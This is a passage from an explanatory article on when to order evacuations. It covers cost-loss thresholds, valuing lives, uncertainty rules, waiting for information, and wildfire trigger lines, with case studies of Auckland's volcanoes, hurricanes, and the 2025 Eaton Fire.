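Auckland, a city of 1.6 million people, lies on a field of small volcanoes. In *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, Wild, Bebbington and colleagues (2023) calculated four thresholds for the probability that an eruption would kill a person at a given location. To calculate R, they added lost output, at NZ$72,000 a person per year, to NZ$100 a day in support for each of the 65% of evacuees who would need somewhere to stay. R came to NZ$23,931 a person for three months and NZ$7,977 for one.

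For V, they tried the Ministry of Transport's figure of NZ$4.46 million and a lower figure, NZ$1.8 million, equal to 25 years of output per person. They set E at 0.65 because 65% of people surveyed said they would wait for an official order, while the rest said they would leave before it.

| | Three-month evacuation | One-month evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| **Life valued at NZ$4.46 million** | 0.00826 | 0.00275 |
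| **Life valued at NZ$1.8 million** | 0.02046 | 0.00682 |

Tripling the length of the evacuation triples its cost and therefore the threshold. Using the higher value of life divides the threshold by about 2.5. The highest threshold, about 2%, is more than seven times the lowest, although the volcanic field and the residents are the same in all four cases.

Nobody knows at the start how long an evacuation will last. Woo suggested that an unnecessary one would last three months on average. Wild and colleagues added the one-month case because magma under Auckland may take only about 9 to 35 days to reach the surface once earthquakes reveal it, so an unnecessary evacuation there might end sooner.

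Their treatment of people who leave early probably makes the thresholds too high. They exclude the 35% who would leave anyway from the lives that the order saves, but include their lost income in its cost. If these people would be away with or without an order, their lost income should be excluded too, which would lower the threshold for three months and the higher value of life from 0.83% to 0.54%. The adjustment should be smaller if an order would keep early leavers away for longer.

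New Zealand's official value of life has also changed. The Ministry of Transport's *Social Cost of Road Crashes and Injuries 2021* traces it to a 1991 estimate of NZ$2 million, which officials had adjusted each year for wages. Greater Auckland's *New values of time and life* (2023) reports that a 1998 survey produced a figure of NZ$4 million, but the government at the time refused to adopt it. In April 2023, the transport agency Waka Kotahi raised the value from NZ$4.88 million to NZ$12.5 million.

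With the new figure, Auckland's thresholds would be 0.29% for three months and 0.10% for one. The figure is itself uncertain. Waka Kotahi's *Monetised benefits and costs manual (MBCM) parameter values* gives a range from NZ$8.1 million, which would put the three-month threshold at 0.45%, to NZ$16.9 million, which would put it at 0.22%. A revision meant for road projects could cut an evacuation threshold by almost two-thirds with no change in the volcano, so an agent's operators need to know where each figure came from and when it was last updated.

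### Earthquake alerts below the damaging level

People who get an earthquake alert usually only have to take cover for a moment, so C is tiny and the threshold can be very low. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) simulated ten million earthquakes with an ideal system that receives each earthquake's final size and location the moment it begins, and counted correct alerts, false alerts and misses. Even with that information, the shaking at any one place typically differs from the forecast by up to a factor of two.

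To compare strategies, they calculated the share of preventable losses that a user would save:

(1 − (1 + f)/r) ÷ (1 + m)

Here f is the number of false alerts per correct alert, m is the number of misses per correct alert, and r is the cost of the damage divided by the cost of acting. The table applies the formula to a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20% of the acceleration of gravity, and for whom damage costs 100 times as much as acting.

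| User acts when the probability of damage is at least | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Losses saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% |

The obvious strategy, acting when the forecast shaking reaches the damaging level (the 50% row), misses 72% of damaging earthquakes. Small earthquakes outnumber large ones by so much that the few that shake a site much harder than expected cause most of the damaging shaking there. A user who waits for a forecast of damage gets no alert for these earthquakes. The cost-loss rule would set this user's threshold at 1%.

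Users whose precautions are expensive should tolerate fewer false alerts. Minson and colleagues imagine a printing company whose presses would suffer $1,000 of damage in an earthquake and cost $200 to shut down. Even a perfect system could save only 80% of the loss, because the company would still pay for each shutdown. The cost-loss threshold is 20%. If the presses jammed at the same level of shaking as in the table, shutting down at a 5% probability would save almost nothing, while shutting down at 10% would save about 24%. A nuclear power station is a harder case, because an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million.

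Data from real earthquakes support setting alert thresholds below the damaging level of shaking. *How low should we alert?* (Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom, 2022) tested ShakeAlert's alert areas against shaking maps of 143 earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 to 7.3. When the system alerted only places where it expected the target level of shaking, the alert area was too small, even with the correct location and magnitude. Setting the threshold below the target reduced missed alerts, and the best settings also gave the longest warnings. Most of the extra alerts went to places likely to feel at least some shaking.

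*Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* reports a similar advantage in simulations of the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. With alerts set at intensity 3 or 4 (weak or light shaking), people in areas that later reached intensity 6 to 8 could have had up to 20 or 30 seconds' warning. The low setting helps because the first estimate of a large earthquake's size is usually too low. Having no false alerts may mean that the alert level is too high. *One-second-lead earthquake warning and impact assessment at Campi Flegrei* reports a test in which the highest setting produced no false alerts but missed half of the earthquakes that reached that level.

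### Putting a price on lives

The volcano thresholds all depend on a price for a human life. Wild and colleagues acknowledge that such a price is incompatible with Kantian ethics, which holds that people are ends in themselves. Economists reply that the price applies to small risks shared by many people. If each of 100,000 people would pay $50 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, and this amount is called the value of a statistical life. The reply is persuasive when nobody knows who will die, but less so when officials already know which street they would leave in danger.

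An evacuation plan implies a value of life even if planners never set one. Auckland's existing plan, which includes no such value, is to evacuate everyone within 5 km of the area where a vent might open. Wild and colleagues calculated the value of life that would justify evacuating as far as the edge of that zone. It is NZ$112.85 million if planners draw the possible vent area to have a 95% chance of containing the vent, and NZ$3.29 million if they draw it to have a 50% chance. NZIER, a New Zealand economics institute, points out that such inconsistencies can lead to avoidable deaths, because authorities would save more people by moving money from measures that cost more per life saved to those that cost less.

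For the town with the 3% threshold, the authorities don't need to put a dollar value on a death, because they are comparing deaths from evacuating with deaths from staying. But this comparison leaves out lost wages, distress and other harms short of death. If an evacuation also cost $2 million and the authorities would spend $10 million to prevent a death, C would rise from 0.3 to 0.5 and the threshold to 5%. Counting only deaths therefore makes the threshold too low whenever leaving causes other losses and staying causes none.

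### When different people bear the costs

The cost-loss rule adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. Most of the 0.3 expected deaths from evacuating the town might be among nursing home residents, while most of the ten people the evacuation could save might live beside the forest. An evacuation can have a lower expected total harm than staying and still be unfair to the people it puts at risk.

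Income differences also affect the threshold. Output per person is NZ$57,000 a year in Waikato and NZ$72,000 in Auckland. If a life is valued equally in both regions, officials would evacuate people in Waikato at a lower probability of death, because each month away from work loses less output there. Wild and colleagues suggest valuing a life at 25 years of local output instead. A three-month evacuation would then cost 1% of that value everywhere, before any support payments. (Their paper gives 4%, apparently an arithmetic error.) This would make the thresholds equal, but only by giving a life in the poorer region a lower value.

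Large businesses cause a similar problem. Auckland's port adds NZ$1.4 billion a year to the economy, so closing it for three months might cost NZ$350 million. Spread over 100,000 evacuees, this loss would raise the highest-value three-month threshold only from 0.83% to 0.95%. If only 1,000 people had to leave, the threshold would be about 13%, and those residents would have to accept a much greater risk of death because they lived near a port. Wild and colleagues question whether different thresholds for different districts would be fair. Officials could instead set the same maximum risk for all residents and handle the port's losses through compensation.

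Researchers disagree about how payments to evacuees affect the threshold. Marzocchi and Woo say that food rations or a living allowance lower it by reducing the cost to evacuees. Wild and colleagues count support payments as an extra cost, which raises it. They differ because they include different people's costs in C. A payment that replaces lost wages moves the loss from a household to the government without changing the total, so it should not change the threshold unless it also persuades more people to leave. The payment can still make the evacuation much fairer.

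### When nobody knows the probability

Experts often disagree about the probability. Suppose half of them put the danger to the town at 1% and half at 8%, and the agent has no reason to trust either group more. Expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability, so the agent can use the average, 4.5%, and evacuate because it is above the 3% threshold. If every estimate were between 5% and 30%, the disagreement would not change the decision, because all of them would be above the threshold.

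Errors also do little harm when the true probability is close to the threshold. If the agent believes the probability is 2% when it is really 4%, keeping people at home causes only 0.1 extra deaths on average. If it is really 30%, the same belief causes 2.7. Underestimating the probability can cause up to 9.7 extra deaths on average, whereas overestimating it can cause at most 0.3, the expected deaths from an unnecessary evacuation. It is therefore more useful for the agent to check whether it has missed a serious danger than to work out whether the probability is 2% or 4%.

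Some decision theorists would drop the probabilities when nobody can defend them. A worst-case rule, also known as minimax, chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the town, the worst outcome is 0.3 deaths after leaving and ten after staying, so the town should evacuate. Minimax regret instead looks at how much worse each action could turn out than the best choice in hindsight:

| | Danger comes | No danger comes | Largest regret |
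|---|---|---|---|
| **Evacuate** | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Stay** | 9.7 | 0 | 9.7 |

This rule also favours evacuation. Neither calculation includes p, so a town that followed either rule would evacuate even if p were one in a million. If it did so every day for a year, about 110 people would die in the evacuations. Supporters can reply that these rules are only for plausible dangers, but the agent then needs a probability below which it ignores a danger.

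Both rules are more useful when experts can at least agree on a range. A worst-case agent then compares the top of the range with 3%. For minimax regret, the largest regret from evacuating comes at the bottom of the range and the largest from staying comes at the top. If the range runs from a to b, on either side of 3%, staying has the larger regret when

10b − 0.3 > 0.3 − 10a

which simplifies to (a + b)/2 > 3%. The agent should therefore evacuate if the middle of the range is above the threshold. For a range of 0.1% to 4%, the worst-case rule favours leaving, while minimax regret favours staying because the midpoint is 2.05%.

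An expected-value agent that gave equal weight to the two ends would make the same choice as minimax regret. It could also give less weight to the 4% if only one doubtful model supported it, which neither of the other rules allows. Minimax regret is a reasonable fallback when nobody can justify any weights. The worst-case rule is harder to defend, partly because it depends heavily on which disasters people imagine. If someone pointed out that the fire might trap a queue of cars and kill 15 people, leaving would have a worse worst case than staying, and an agent following the rule would keep everyone at home however unlikely the trap was.

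### Caps on the chance of deaths

Authorities can also set a maximum risk and evacuate people whenever their risk would exceed it. Land-use planning guidance in New Zealand and Australia treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable. Wild and colleagues note that using this figure to order evacuations in Auckland would produce larger zones than any of their four thresholds.

Suppose the town has 4,000 residents and the danger would kill ten of them. Each person's risk then reaches 1 in 10,000 when p is 4%, so at 3.5% the cap would keep people at home even though leaving would save lives on average. In a town of 1,000 with the same expected deaths, the cap would require evacuation at 1%. But evacuating would expose each resident to a risk of 3 in 10,000, which exceeds the cap. A yearly cap also doesn't specify how much of the year's allowance one emergency may use.

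A cap protects individuals. An agent that only minimises total expected deaths might leave a small group at high risk because moving everyone else as well would raise the total. In most such cases, it is better to calculate a separate threshold for that group, so that its members leave while the others stay. If the group can't leave alone, a cap may be worth some extra expected deaths, and officials have to decide how many.

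Another kind of cap limits the chance of a large disaster. If the town tolerated no more than a 1% chance of losing ten people at once, it would have to evacuate at 2%, even though evacuating would cause 0.3 expected deaths and avert only 0.2. Some safety regulators use a more detailed version. They plot how often accidents kill at least n people, which is called an FN curve, and consider the risk too high if the curve rises above a set line. Marzocchi and Woo object that there is no clear basis for where to draw the line. They cite an argument by Evans that choices are consistent only if the criterion is the expected value of some function of the number of deaths.

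That function doesn't have to weight every death equally. If people think that losing ten neighbours in one night is twice as bad as losing ten people in separate accidents, the agent can count the disaster as 20 deaths and lower the threshold to 1.5%. Unlike with a fixed cap, the agent still weighs the cost of evacuating.

Officials can also limit the share of dangers that the agent misses. Minson, Cochran and colleagues (2022), in *What to expect when you are expecting earthquake early warning*, propose setting earthquake alerts to meet a performance target, such as warning users in at least 95% of cases when a given level of shaking occurs. For evacuations, such a target can cause more deaths than it prevents. In the 1,000 occasions described earlier, an agent using the 3% threshold catches 15 of 19 dangers, or 79%. To reach 95%, it would have to order about 610 more evacuations on occasions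 when the probability of danger was only 0.5%. Those orders would cause about 183 deaths and prevent about 30.

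## Acting now or waiting for better information

The cost-loss rule allows only two choices, leaving now or staying for good, but officials can often wait an hour and decide then. Fires and storms are easier to forecast when they are close, so waiting usually improves the estimate, but it also leaves people less time to get out. An agent has to judge whether what it could learn is worth the delay.

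### Sending a drone first

In the town with the 3% threshold, evacuating causes 0.3 deaths on average, and a fire that reaches the town while everyone is still at home kills ten people on average. Suppose officials can send a drone to look at the fire. Its report takes an hour and is right 90% of the time, both when the fire will reach the town and when it won't. Evacuating after the report gives people less time to get out, so if the fire comes, one more person dies on average than if they had left immediately.

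If the fire is coming, the drone reports it 90% of the time, and the late evacuation causes 1.3 expected deaths. The other 10% of the time, the drone gives a false all-clear, the town stays and ten people die. The average is 2.17 deaths. If the fire is not coming, there is a 10% chance of a needless evacuation, which adds 0.03. With a probability of fire p, the expected deaths from looking first are

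2.17p + 0.03(1 − p) = 0.03 + 2.14p

| Probability of fire | Leave now | Never leave | Look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.46 |

The town should do nothing if the probability of fire is below about 0.4%, send the drone first if it is between 0.4% and 12.6%, and evacuate at once if it is higher. At 10%, the town would evacuate under the cost-loss rule alone, but sending the drone first saves about 0.06 lives on average. Waiting for the drone also carries a 1% chance that the fire arrives after a false all-clear and kills ten people, and officials should know this before they agree to wait.

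The value of information is how much the expected loss falls if the agent observes something before deciding. At 3%, the drone's report cuts expected deaths from 0.30 to 0.09, so it is worth about 0.21 lives. The report is worth the most at 3% because, without it, the agent would have no reason to prefer leaving or staying.

When the probability of fire is 20%, waiting for the drone's report leads to 0.16 more expected deaths than leaving at once. An instant report would save 0.02 lives, but the hour's delay loses 0.18. Above about 22%, even an instant report would be worthless, because the probability of fire would stay above 3% after an all-clear and the town should leave whatever the drone finds.

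A less reliable drone is useful over a narrower range. If its report were right just 70% of the time, the town should look first only between about 1.5% and 5.5%.

### Choosing again after each report

An agent may get many chances to wait. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard model for this kind of repeated choice. It has these parts:

- States, which are the possible situations, such as a fire 6 km away and heading for the town. The agent cannot see which one is true.
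- Actions, such as ordering an evacuation, sending a drone or waiting.
- Transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving from one state to another after each action.
- Observations, and the probability of each one in each state. The drone's 90% accuracy is an example.
- Costs, which here are expected deaths.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the agent can ignore how the fire reached its current position. Since the agent can't see the state, it chooses actions based on its belief about the state, which it updates with Bayes' rule after each observation. A policy gives an action for every belief the agent might hold.

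Kim and Bickel, in *Roads or Radar*, a study of hurricane evacuation, give the agent three options at each step: ignore the storm, act or wait. In the notation of the cost-loss rule, their recursion is roughly

V_j(p) = min{ pL, C + pL_j, w + Σ P(o) V_{j+1}(p_o) }

V_j(p) is the lowest expected loss the agent can achieve from step j on when it puts the probability of danger at p. The first option is to stay for good and risk the whole loss L. The second is to leave now, which incurs a loss of C and still risks L_j, the loss that an evacuation starting at step j can't prevent. The third is to wait, which incurs a loss of w, and then choose again. P(o) is the probability of receiving report o, and p_o is the agent's probability of danger after receiving it.

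The agent solves the recursion backwards from the last moment at which it can act. In the town, suppose p is 10%. There is an 18% chance that the drone will report a fire, which would raise p to 50%. Leaving would then result in 0.8 expected deaths (0.3 + 0.5) and staying in five, so the agent would leave. There is an 82% chance of an all-clear, which would lower p to 1.2%, and staying would then result in 0.12 expected deaths. Weighting 0.8 and 0.12 by their chances gives 0.24, the figure in the table.

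Now suppose the drone can fly again, but if the town waits for the second report before leaving and the fire comes, four people die instead of one. After a first report of fire, the town should still leave at once. After an all-clear, a second flight cuts expected deaths from 0.12 to 0.09. The option of a second flight therefore reduces the expected deaths under a policy of looking first from 0.244 to 0.217, and makes looking first worthwhile up to about 15%. An agent that ignored this option would evacuate a little too readily.

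Kim and Bickel also require the average of the agent's possible future estimates to equal its current one. In the town, the agent has an 18% chance of moving to an estimate of 50% and an 82% chance of moving to 1.2%, which average out to its current 10%. If an agent expects the next forecast to raise its estimate on average, it should raise the estimate now. The reason to wait is that the next forecast may move the estimate far enough in either direction to change the decision.

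The costs of an evacuation can't be recovered once people are on the road, so the main question is when to stop waiting. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. In *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, Regnier and Harr (2006) compared an agent that plans for later forecasts with one that applies the cost-loss rule afresh to each forecast. In examples for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, planning ahead cut expected costs by up to 8%, a modest gain for a much harder calculation. *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, a separate paper by Regnier and Harr, describes full optimisation during a real storm as unrealistic in most cases, because officials can rarely put numbers on how forecasts will change or what a delay will cost.

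### What waiting is worth in a hurricane

Hurricane forecasts become much more accurate over the last three days before landfall. Kim and Bickel list the US National Hurricane Center's error circles for 2007, which should contain the storm's centre two-thirds of the time. The radius was 72 km for a forecast 12 hours ahead, 230 km for 48 hours and 332 km for 72 hours. Forecasts have improved since then, but their errors still grow with lead time.

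Regnier (2008), in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, modeled storm movement from historical tracks. With typical clearance times, officials who accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must expect at least 76% of their evacuations to be false alarms. In some places the figure is over 90%.

Officials can reduce false alarms without missing more hurricanes if faster evacuation lets them decide later. Regnier estimated that cutting the lead time for major population centres from 72 to 48 hours before landfall would save hundreds of millions of dollars a year on average. In *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, Regnier (2020) repeated the analysis with real forecasts from 2014 to 2018 and found that, for some regions that must decide 48 to 72 hours ahead, each six-hour reduction in lead time can cut the false alarm rate by more than 10%.

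Two places with the same probability of danger can need different decisions, because waiting improves the forecast more in some places than in others. In their paper on information forecasting, Regnier and Harr imagine two officials who both face a 30% chance of hurricane-force winds in 36 hours. In Miami, the forecast is unlikely to improve much for at least 12 hours, so the official might as well order the evacuation now. In Norfolk, it should improve sharply in the next 6 to 12 hours, so waiting may be better if a faster evacuation is still possible afterwards. The model uses only the tracks of past storms, so it is too crude to set a real deadline.

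Virginia's evacuation order for Hurricane Florence in 2018 came early and proved unnecessary. The governor gave it four or five days before the expected landfall, when forecasters thought the storm would arrive near the state's southern border. Florence turned and struck much further south. Shafiee-Jood, a researcher quoted in WVTF's *UVA hopes to improve hurricane evacuation orders* (2024), called it an $80 million decision, because the state had paid for shelters and supplies that it did not use. The order may still have been reasonable, depending on how likely the storm seemed to hit Virginia at the time and how much of the $80 million the state could have saved by waiting a day.

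Kim and Bickel ask whether a government should spend money on roads, so that it can decide later, or on better forecasts. The town faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Extra buses might clear it an hour faster, so that leaving after the drone's report causes no additional deaths. A more accurate drone might be right 99% of the time. At a 10% probability of fire, the buses would cut the expected deaths from looking first from 0.24 to 0.15, and the more accurate drone would cut them to 0.14. The drone does slightly better on these figures, but the buses would still help on a night when drones cannot fly.

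### How emergency managers handled a disguised hurricane

*Informational Determinants of Large-Area Hurricane Evacuations* (Dormady, Fasano and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments on what makes officials order an evacuation earlier or later. The details below come from *Higher numeracy skills led to better hurricane evacuation decisions by government officials* (Arenschield, 2021), a summary written when the study first appeared online. The participants were 81 emergency managers and other public safety officials, mostly from coastal states, and 227 university students. They took a test of their understanding of probability, then received a series of advisories about an approaching storm. At each advisory, they could decide whether to evacuate, whom and when. The storm was Hurricane Rita, which struck near the Texas–Louisiana border in 2005, but the researchers did not tell the participants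 this.

Each participant saw a randomly assigned amount of forecast information. Those with the fullest information, including alternative tracks, gave communities between 16.6 and 22.8 more hours to leave. More numerate emergency managers were almost twice as likely as less numerate ones to give extra time, and they gave 8.8 hours more. Participants knowingly ordered out far more people than necessary, but numeracy reduced the number of excess evacuees by more than half.

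The effect of information is the stronger result because the researchers randomly assigned what each official saw, whereas numeracy may go along with experience or training that also affects decisions. Using one real storm let the researchers judge decisions against a known outcome. But Rita did strike, so earlier orders for the right places counted as better. If the storm had turned away as Florence did, the same orders would have been false alarms. The experiment shows that officials act sooner when they see the whole forecast, but researchers would need to repeat it with storms that missed to show that officials time their orders well.

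### Trigger lines for wildfires

Fire commanders seldom have time to solve a recursion, so many use a trigger. They choose a place on the map in advance and tell people to leave when the fire reaches it. The usual choice is a prominent feature, such as a ridgeline (Li et al., 2015). A ridge is easy to recognise, but it may be too close to the town for people to get out in time.

A calculated trigger line marks the points from which a fire would take as long to reach the town as the town would take to evacuate. In the opening example of a fire 8 km from a town of 4,000, evacuation takes two and a half hours. If the fire moves at 2 km an hour, the line is 5 km from the town. If the wind doubles the fire's speed, the line is 10 km out, and the fire has already crossed it when the camera first detects the smoke.

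Drawing the line from average times is riskier than it sounds. Kalogeropoulos, in *Avoiding Dire Wildfire Evacuations with Probabilistic Trigger Boundaries*, treats both the time available and the time required as uncertain, and compares them with a reliability index:

β = (average time available − average time required) ÷ √(σ_a² + σ_r²)

Here σ_a and σ_r are the standard deviations of the two times, which measure how widely they vary. If both times follow a bell curve, β gives the probability that everyone gets out. Suppose the standard deviation is one hour for the fire's arrival time and half an hour for the clearance time. With the slower fire at the 5 km line, the two averages are equal, so β is zero and the chance that everyone gets out in time is only 50%. With the fire at 8 km, the chance is 91%. For a 95% chance, officials would have to give the order when the fire was 8.7 km away.

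Kalogeropoulos applied this method to the fire that killed 104 people at Mati in Greece in 2018. Four evacuation simulations put the clearance time between 57 and 89 minutes, with an average of about 75. At the fire's average speed of 35 metres a minute, a simple trigger line would have been 2.6 km out. The fire reached 110 metres a minute in bursts, which would have put the line more than 8 km out. More than 500 fire simulations indicated that it was already too late for a safe evacuation when the fire was first detected, so no trigger could have made one possible, though earlier detection or better roads might have.

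The size of the protected area depends heavily on how fast people can move. In *Wildland firefighter entrapment avoidance*, Fryer, Dennison and Cova (2013) drew trigger lines for firefighters escaping on foot, in fire engines and in bulldozers, and found that evacuation travel time mattered more than any other factor. In earlier programs, planners had to supply this time themselves. Li, Cova and Dennison (2019) instead combined a fire simulation with a traffic simulation, which should give a better estimate for a town with few roads out.

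A trigger line based on travel time is drawn as if the fire were certain to arrive. Because it leaves out the chance that the wind will turn, it may trigger an evacuation when the probability of danger is below the decision threshold. Officials can correct for this by also requiring that the probability reach the threshold, or by moving the line outwards only in the directions from which fire is likely. They also need to know where the fire is to use the line.

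### The Eaton Fire in Altadena

The Eaton Fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on 7 January 2025 in the mountains above Altadena, near Los Angeles. Half an hour later, high winds grounded every aircraft. Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), which the county fire department commissioned, gives a minute-by-minute account of the night.

Lake Avenue runs north to south through Altadena. At 7:26 p.m., the county ordered people out of several zones east of it, and at 9:00 p.m. it extended the orders to the zones next to the avenue. The fire was spreading mainly east, as a 1993 fire in the same hills had, and commanders regarded the area up to Lake Avenue as a buffer. The fire was also moving west across the slopes above the town, where nobody on the ground could see it. A National Guard satellite programme recorded the movement, but commanders did not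 have its images that night.

At 11:20 p.m., the wind in a canyon above northern Altadena began to align with the canyon. By 2:00 a.m., the fire was throwing embers deeper into the town. At 2:18, an officer at the command post overheard a radio report that the fire was spreading east and west, and began working out which zones west of Lake Avenue should leave. Those residents received their orders at 3:25. The main front crossed the avenue at about 5:15. All but one of the 19 people who died were west of Lake Avenue, according to LAist's *New report on Eaton Fire evacuation alerts finds ‘no failure’ by officials*.

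The order came almost two hours before the main front arrived. But embers had crossed the avenue long before the front did, and at 2:33 a police officer reported a whole street on fire on the west side. A trigger line for a wind-driven fire therefore has to allow for embers, which Citygate Associates modelled as landing up to a mile ahead. It also has to allow for the time officials need to act. The orders came 67 minutes after the radio report, and a fire moving at 2 km an hour would cover more than 2 km in that time.

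### What a rule fixed in advance would have done

Reviewers still disagree about what the commanders knew and when. The recorded events do show when various simple rules would have applied to the area west of Lake Avenue:

| Rule | When it would have applied | Time before the actual order |
|---|---|---|
| Warn every zone next to one under an evacuation order | 9:00 p.m. at the latest | 6 h 25 min |
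| Order people out at the first emergency call reporting fire in the area | 10:50 p.m. | 4 h 35 min |
| Order people out when a fire officer reports a building on fire there | 11:49 p.m. | 3 h 36 min |
| Order people out at the first building fire that damage records confirm | 12:55 a.m. | 2 h 30 min |
| Order people out when crews see the fire moving west above Lake Avenue | 2:18 a.m. | 1 h 7 min |

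Nobody could have followed the fourth rule exactly, because it depends on damage records that inspectors compiled afterwards. However, a sheriff's deputy reported that fire at the time. Following even the last rule would have gained over an hour if the zones and the message had been ready.

If clearing the west side took three hours, the order would have had to go out by 9:55 p.m. to get everyone out before the 12:55 a.m. fire. None of the four rules for orders would have applied by then. Only the rule about neighbouring zones would have, and it would have led to a warning, which many people might have ignored. Citygate Associates note that commanders sometimes warned neighbouring zones that night, but no policy required it.

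Each early report was weak evidence on its own. According to a synopsis published by Los Angeles County, none of the addresses in the first emergency calls appear in the damage records. Citygate Associates think fallen power lines started many of the fires before midnight. An agent could still have combined the reports. Suppose it gave a 1% chance that the fire was spreading into the west side, and considered each report of a fire there three times as likely if the fire was spreading there as if it wasn't. Three independent reports, such as those at 11:49, 12:35 and 12:55, would have raised the probability to 21%. If the wind had brought down power lines all over town, the three reports might have been worth only as much as two independent ones, which would have raised it to 8%.

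With those odds, losing the aircraft changes the decision. If the west side had the same thresholds as the invented town, an agent that expected a drone report within the hour should wait at 8%, because looking first is best up to 12.6%. If nothing can fly and no other useful report is due, the threshold falls back to 3% and the agent should order people out. A commander who can no longer get more information should therefore evacuate sooner, though in practice it is easy to keep waiting for confirmation that nobody can provide.

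A default written into the trigger could guard against this. For example, if no report of the fire's position has arrived for 30 minutes, the agent could assume that the fire has been moving at the fastest plausible speed in every direction the wind allows. Los Angeles County's *Timeline Overview of Eaton Fire* lists gusts of 85 miles an hour at 7:00 p.m. With winds that strong, this default would probably have put western Altadena under a warning early in the evening, along with many places that never burned.

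The main thing missing from the table is the number of such places. It is easy to find a rule that would have worked on a night whose outcome is known, so a fair test would count every other night on which the rule would have applied. In 1993, the fire in the same hills destroyed 196 buildings, but crews stopped it before it went deep into the communities, so evacuating the west side at the first call might have been unnecessary. The rule about neighbouring zones is the easiest to justify, because a needless warning does much less harm than a needless order.

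Waiting also pushed the order into the middle of the night. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of Facebook users in each 2.4 km square before and during the Eaton and Palisades fires. Where orders came late or at night, a smaller share of people left and delays were longer. Neighbourhoods differ in other ways, so the hour may not explain the whole difference. But an agent that foresees giving an order at 3 a.m. should count the slower response against waiting. In the invented town, if leaving after the drone's report lost five lives instead of one, looking first would be worthwhile only up to 4.7%, and at 8% the town should leave at once even with a drone available.

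### Moving some people now and warning the rest

Officials can also hedge by giving orders in stages. Suppose the streets beside the forest hold a quarter of the town's residents but would suffer eight of the ten deaths. Evacuating only those streets causes 0.075 expected deaths, so their threshold is about 0.9%. The threshold for the rest of the town is 0.225 ÷ 2, or about 11%. If the extra deaths from leaving late are divided in the same way as the other deaths from the fire, the plans compare as follows at a 10% probability of fire:

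| Plan | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Everyone leaves now | 0.30 |
| Everyone waits for the drone | 0.24 |
| The forest streets leave now and the rest wait for the drone | 0.15 |

The staged plan is best because it evacuates the people most endangered by waiting and keeps the option of not moving the others.

An evacuation warning is another kind of hedge. It gives people time to pack, fetch relatives and bring buses to the nursing home while the drone is in the air. Suppose a warning to the whole town causes 0.02 expected deaths, because some frail people leave early, and halves the extra deaths from leaving after the report. Expected deaths from warning people and looking first would then be 0.05 + 1.69p. The town should send the drone without a warning if p is below about 4.4%, send it with a warning if p is between 4.4% and about 14.8%, and leave at once if p is higher. The warning raises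 the probability at which the town should stop waiting, because leaving late is less dangerous for people who have already packed.

Staged evacuation can fail if people do not leave in their assigned stage. Shafiee-Jood told WVTF that many groups leave before a hurricane evacuation order, while others ignore it. If the rest of the town leaves at the same time as residents of the forest streets, the road may jam when the people in most danger need it. The opposite problem occurred in Altadena. According to the Los Angeles County synopsis, social media posts that the fire was moving east made some residents west of Lake Avenue complacent and reluctant to leave.

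The county issued its orders in stages that night, from east to west, but had not decided in advance what would trigger the next one. A staged plan can set a trigger for every step. For example, zones next to a zone under an evacuation order might automatically receive a warning, and that warning might become an order as soon as a firefighter or deputy reports a burning building inside the zone. Under such a plan, western Altadena would have received a warning by 9:00 p.m. and an order before midnight.

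## Leaving or sheltering, and whom to move first

Officials who evacuate an area in stages already treat some streets differently from others. They can also tell some people to leave town, others to move upstairs and others to go indoors. Daniel Gerstein and Andrew Lauland of RAND, a US research organisation, wrote in Domestic Preparedness during the 2017 hurricane season that the choice between evacuating everyone and evacuating no one may be a "false dichotomy". FEMA's *Planning Considerations* (2019), a guide for state and local governments, advises moving as few people as necessary the shortest distance to safety, and considering shelter in place first wherever feasible.

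### Five ways to protect people

| Action | Hazards it suits | Time it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate everyone | A danger that could cover the whole place, such as a storm surge over a low island | Many hours or days |
| Evacuate by zone | A danger whose reach officials can map, such as a storm surge or a wildfire | Hours |
| Move to upper floors | A flood or tsunami, if buildings are strong and taller than the water | Minutes |
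| Shelter in place | A danger that passes quickly or that walls keep out, such as a tornado or a brief toxic cloud | Minutes or less |
| Move only the most exposed | A danger that is still unlikely or that threatens few people | Depends on the group, and often longest for frail people |

Sheltering becomes harder the longer it lasts. In its guide, FEMA advises households to keep three days to two weeks of supplies. A building without water or power can become dangerous even if the hazard never enters it.

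Floods show how the best action changes as time runs out. *Evacuation during flooding* (2013) describes a doctoral thesis by Bas Kolen, who argued that contingency plans concentrate too much on getting people out beforehand, when moving to a higher floor can be wiser. Suppose a flood is certain to come. People upstairs have a probability u of dying, people caught on the road have a probability r, and q is the chance of getting clear in time. Leaving is safer when

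(1 − q)r < u

If u is 2% and r is 20%, people should leave only if their chance of getting clear is above 90%. At 80%, leaving is twice as deadly as going upstairs.

The flood of July 2021 killed 134 people in Germany's Ahr Valley. Silva, Eleutério and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of early warning and evacuation on human losses*, simulated it with different warnings and responses. Only 17.5% of the people affected had received a warning with evacuation instructions, and most realised they had to leave only when the water reached them. With the actual warnings, the middle half of the simulations gave 140 to 162 deaths, compared with 118 real deaths in the simulated area. Fast warnings and a prompt response cut the range to 22 to 39. In the simulations where everyone went upstairs instead, the range was 111 to 133.

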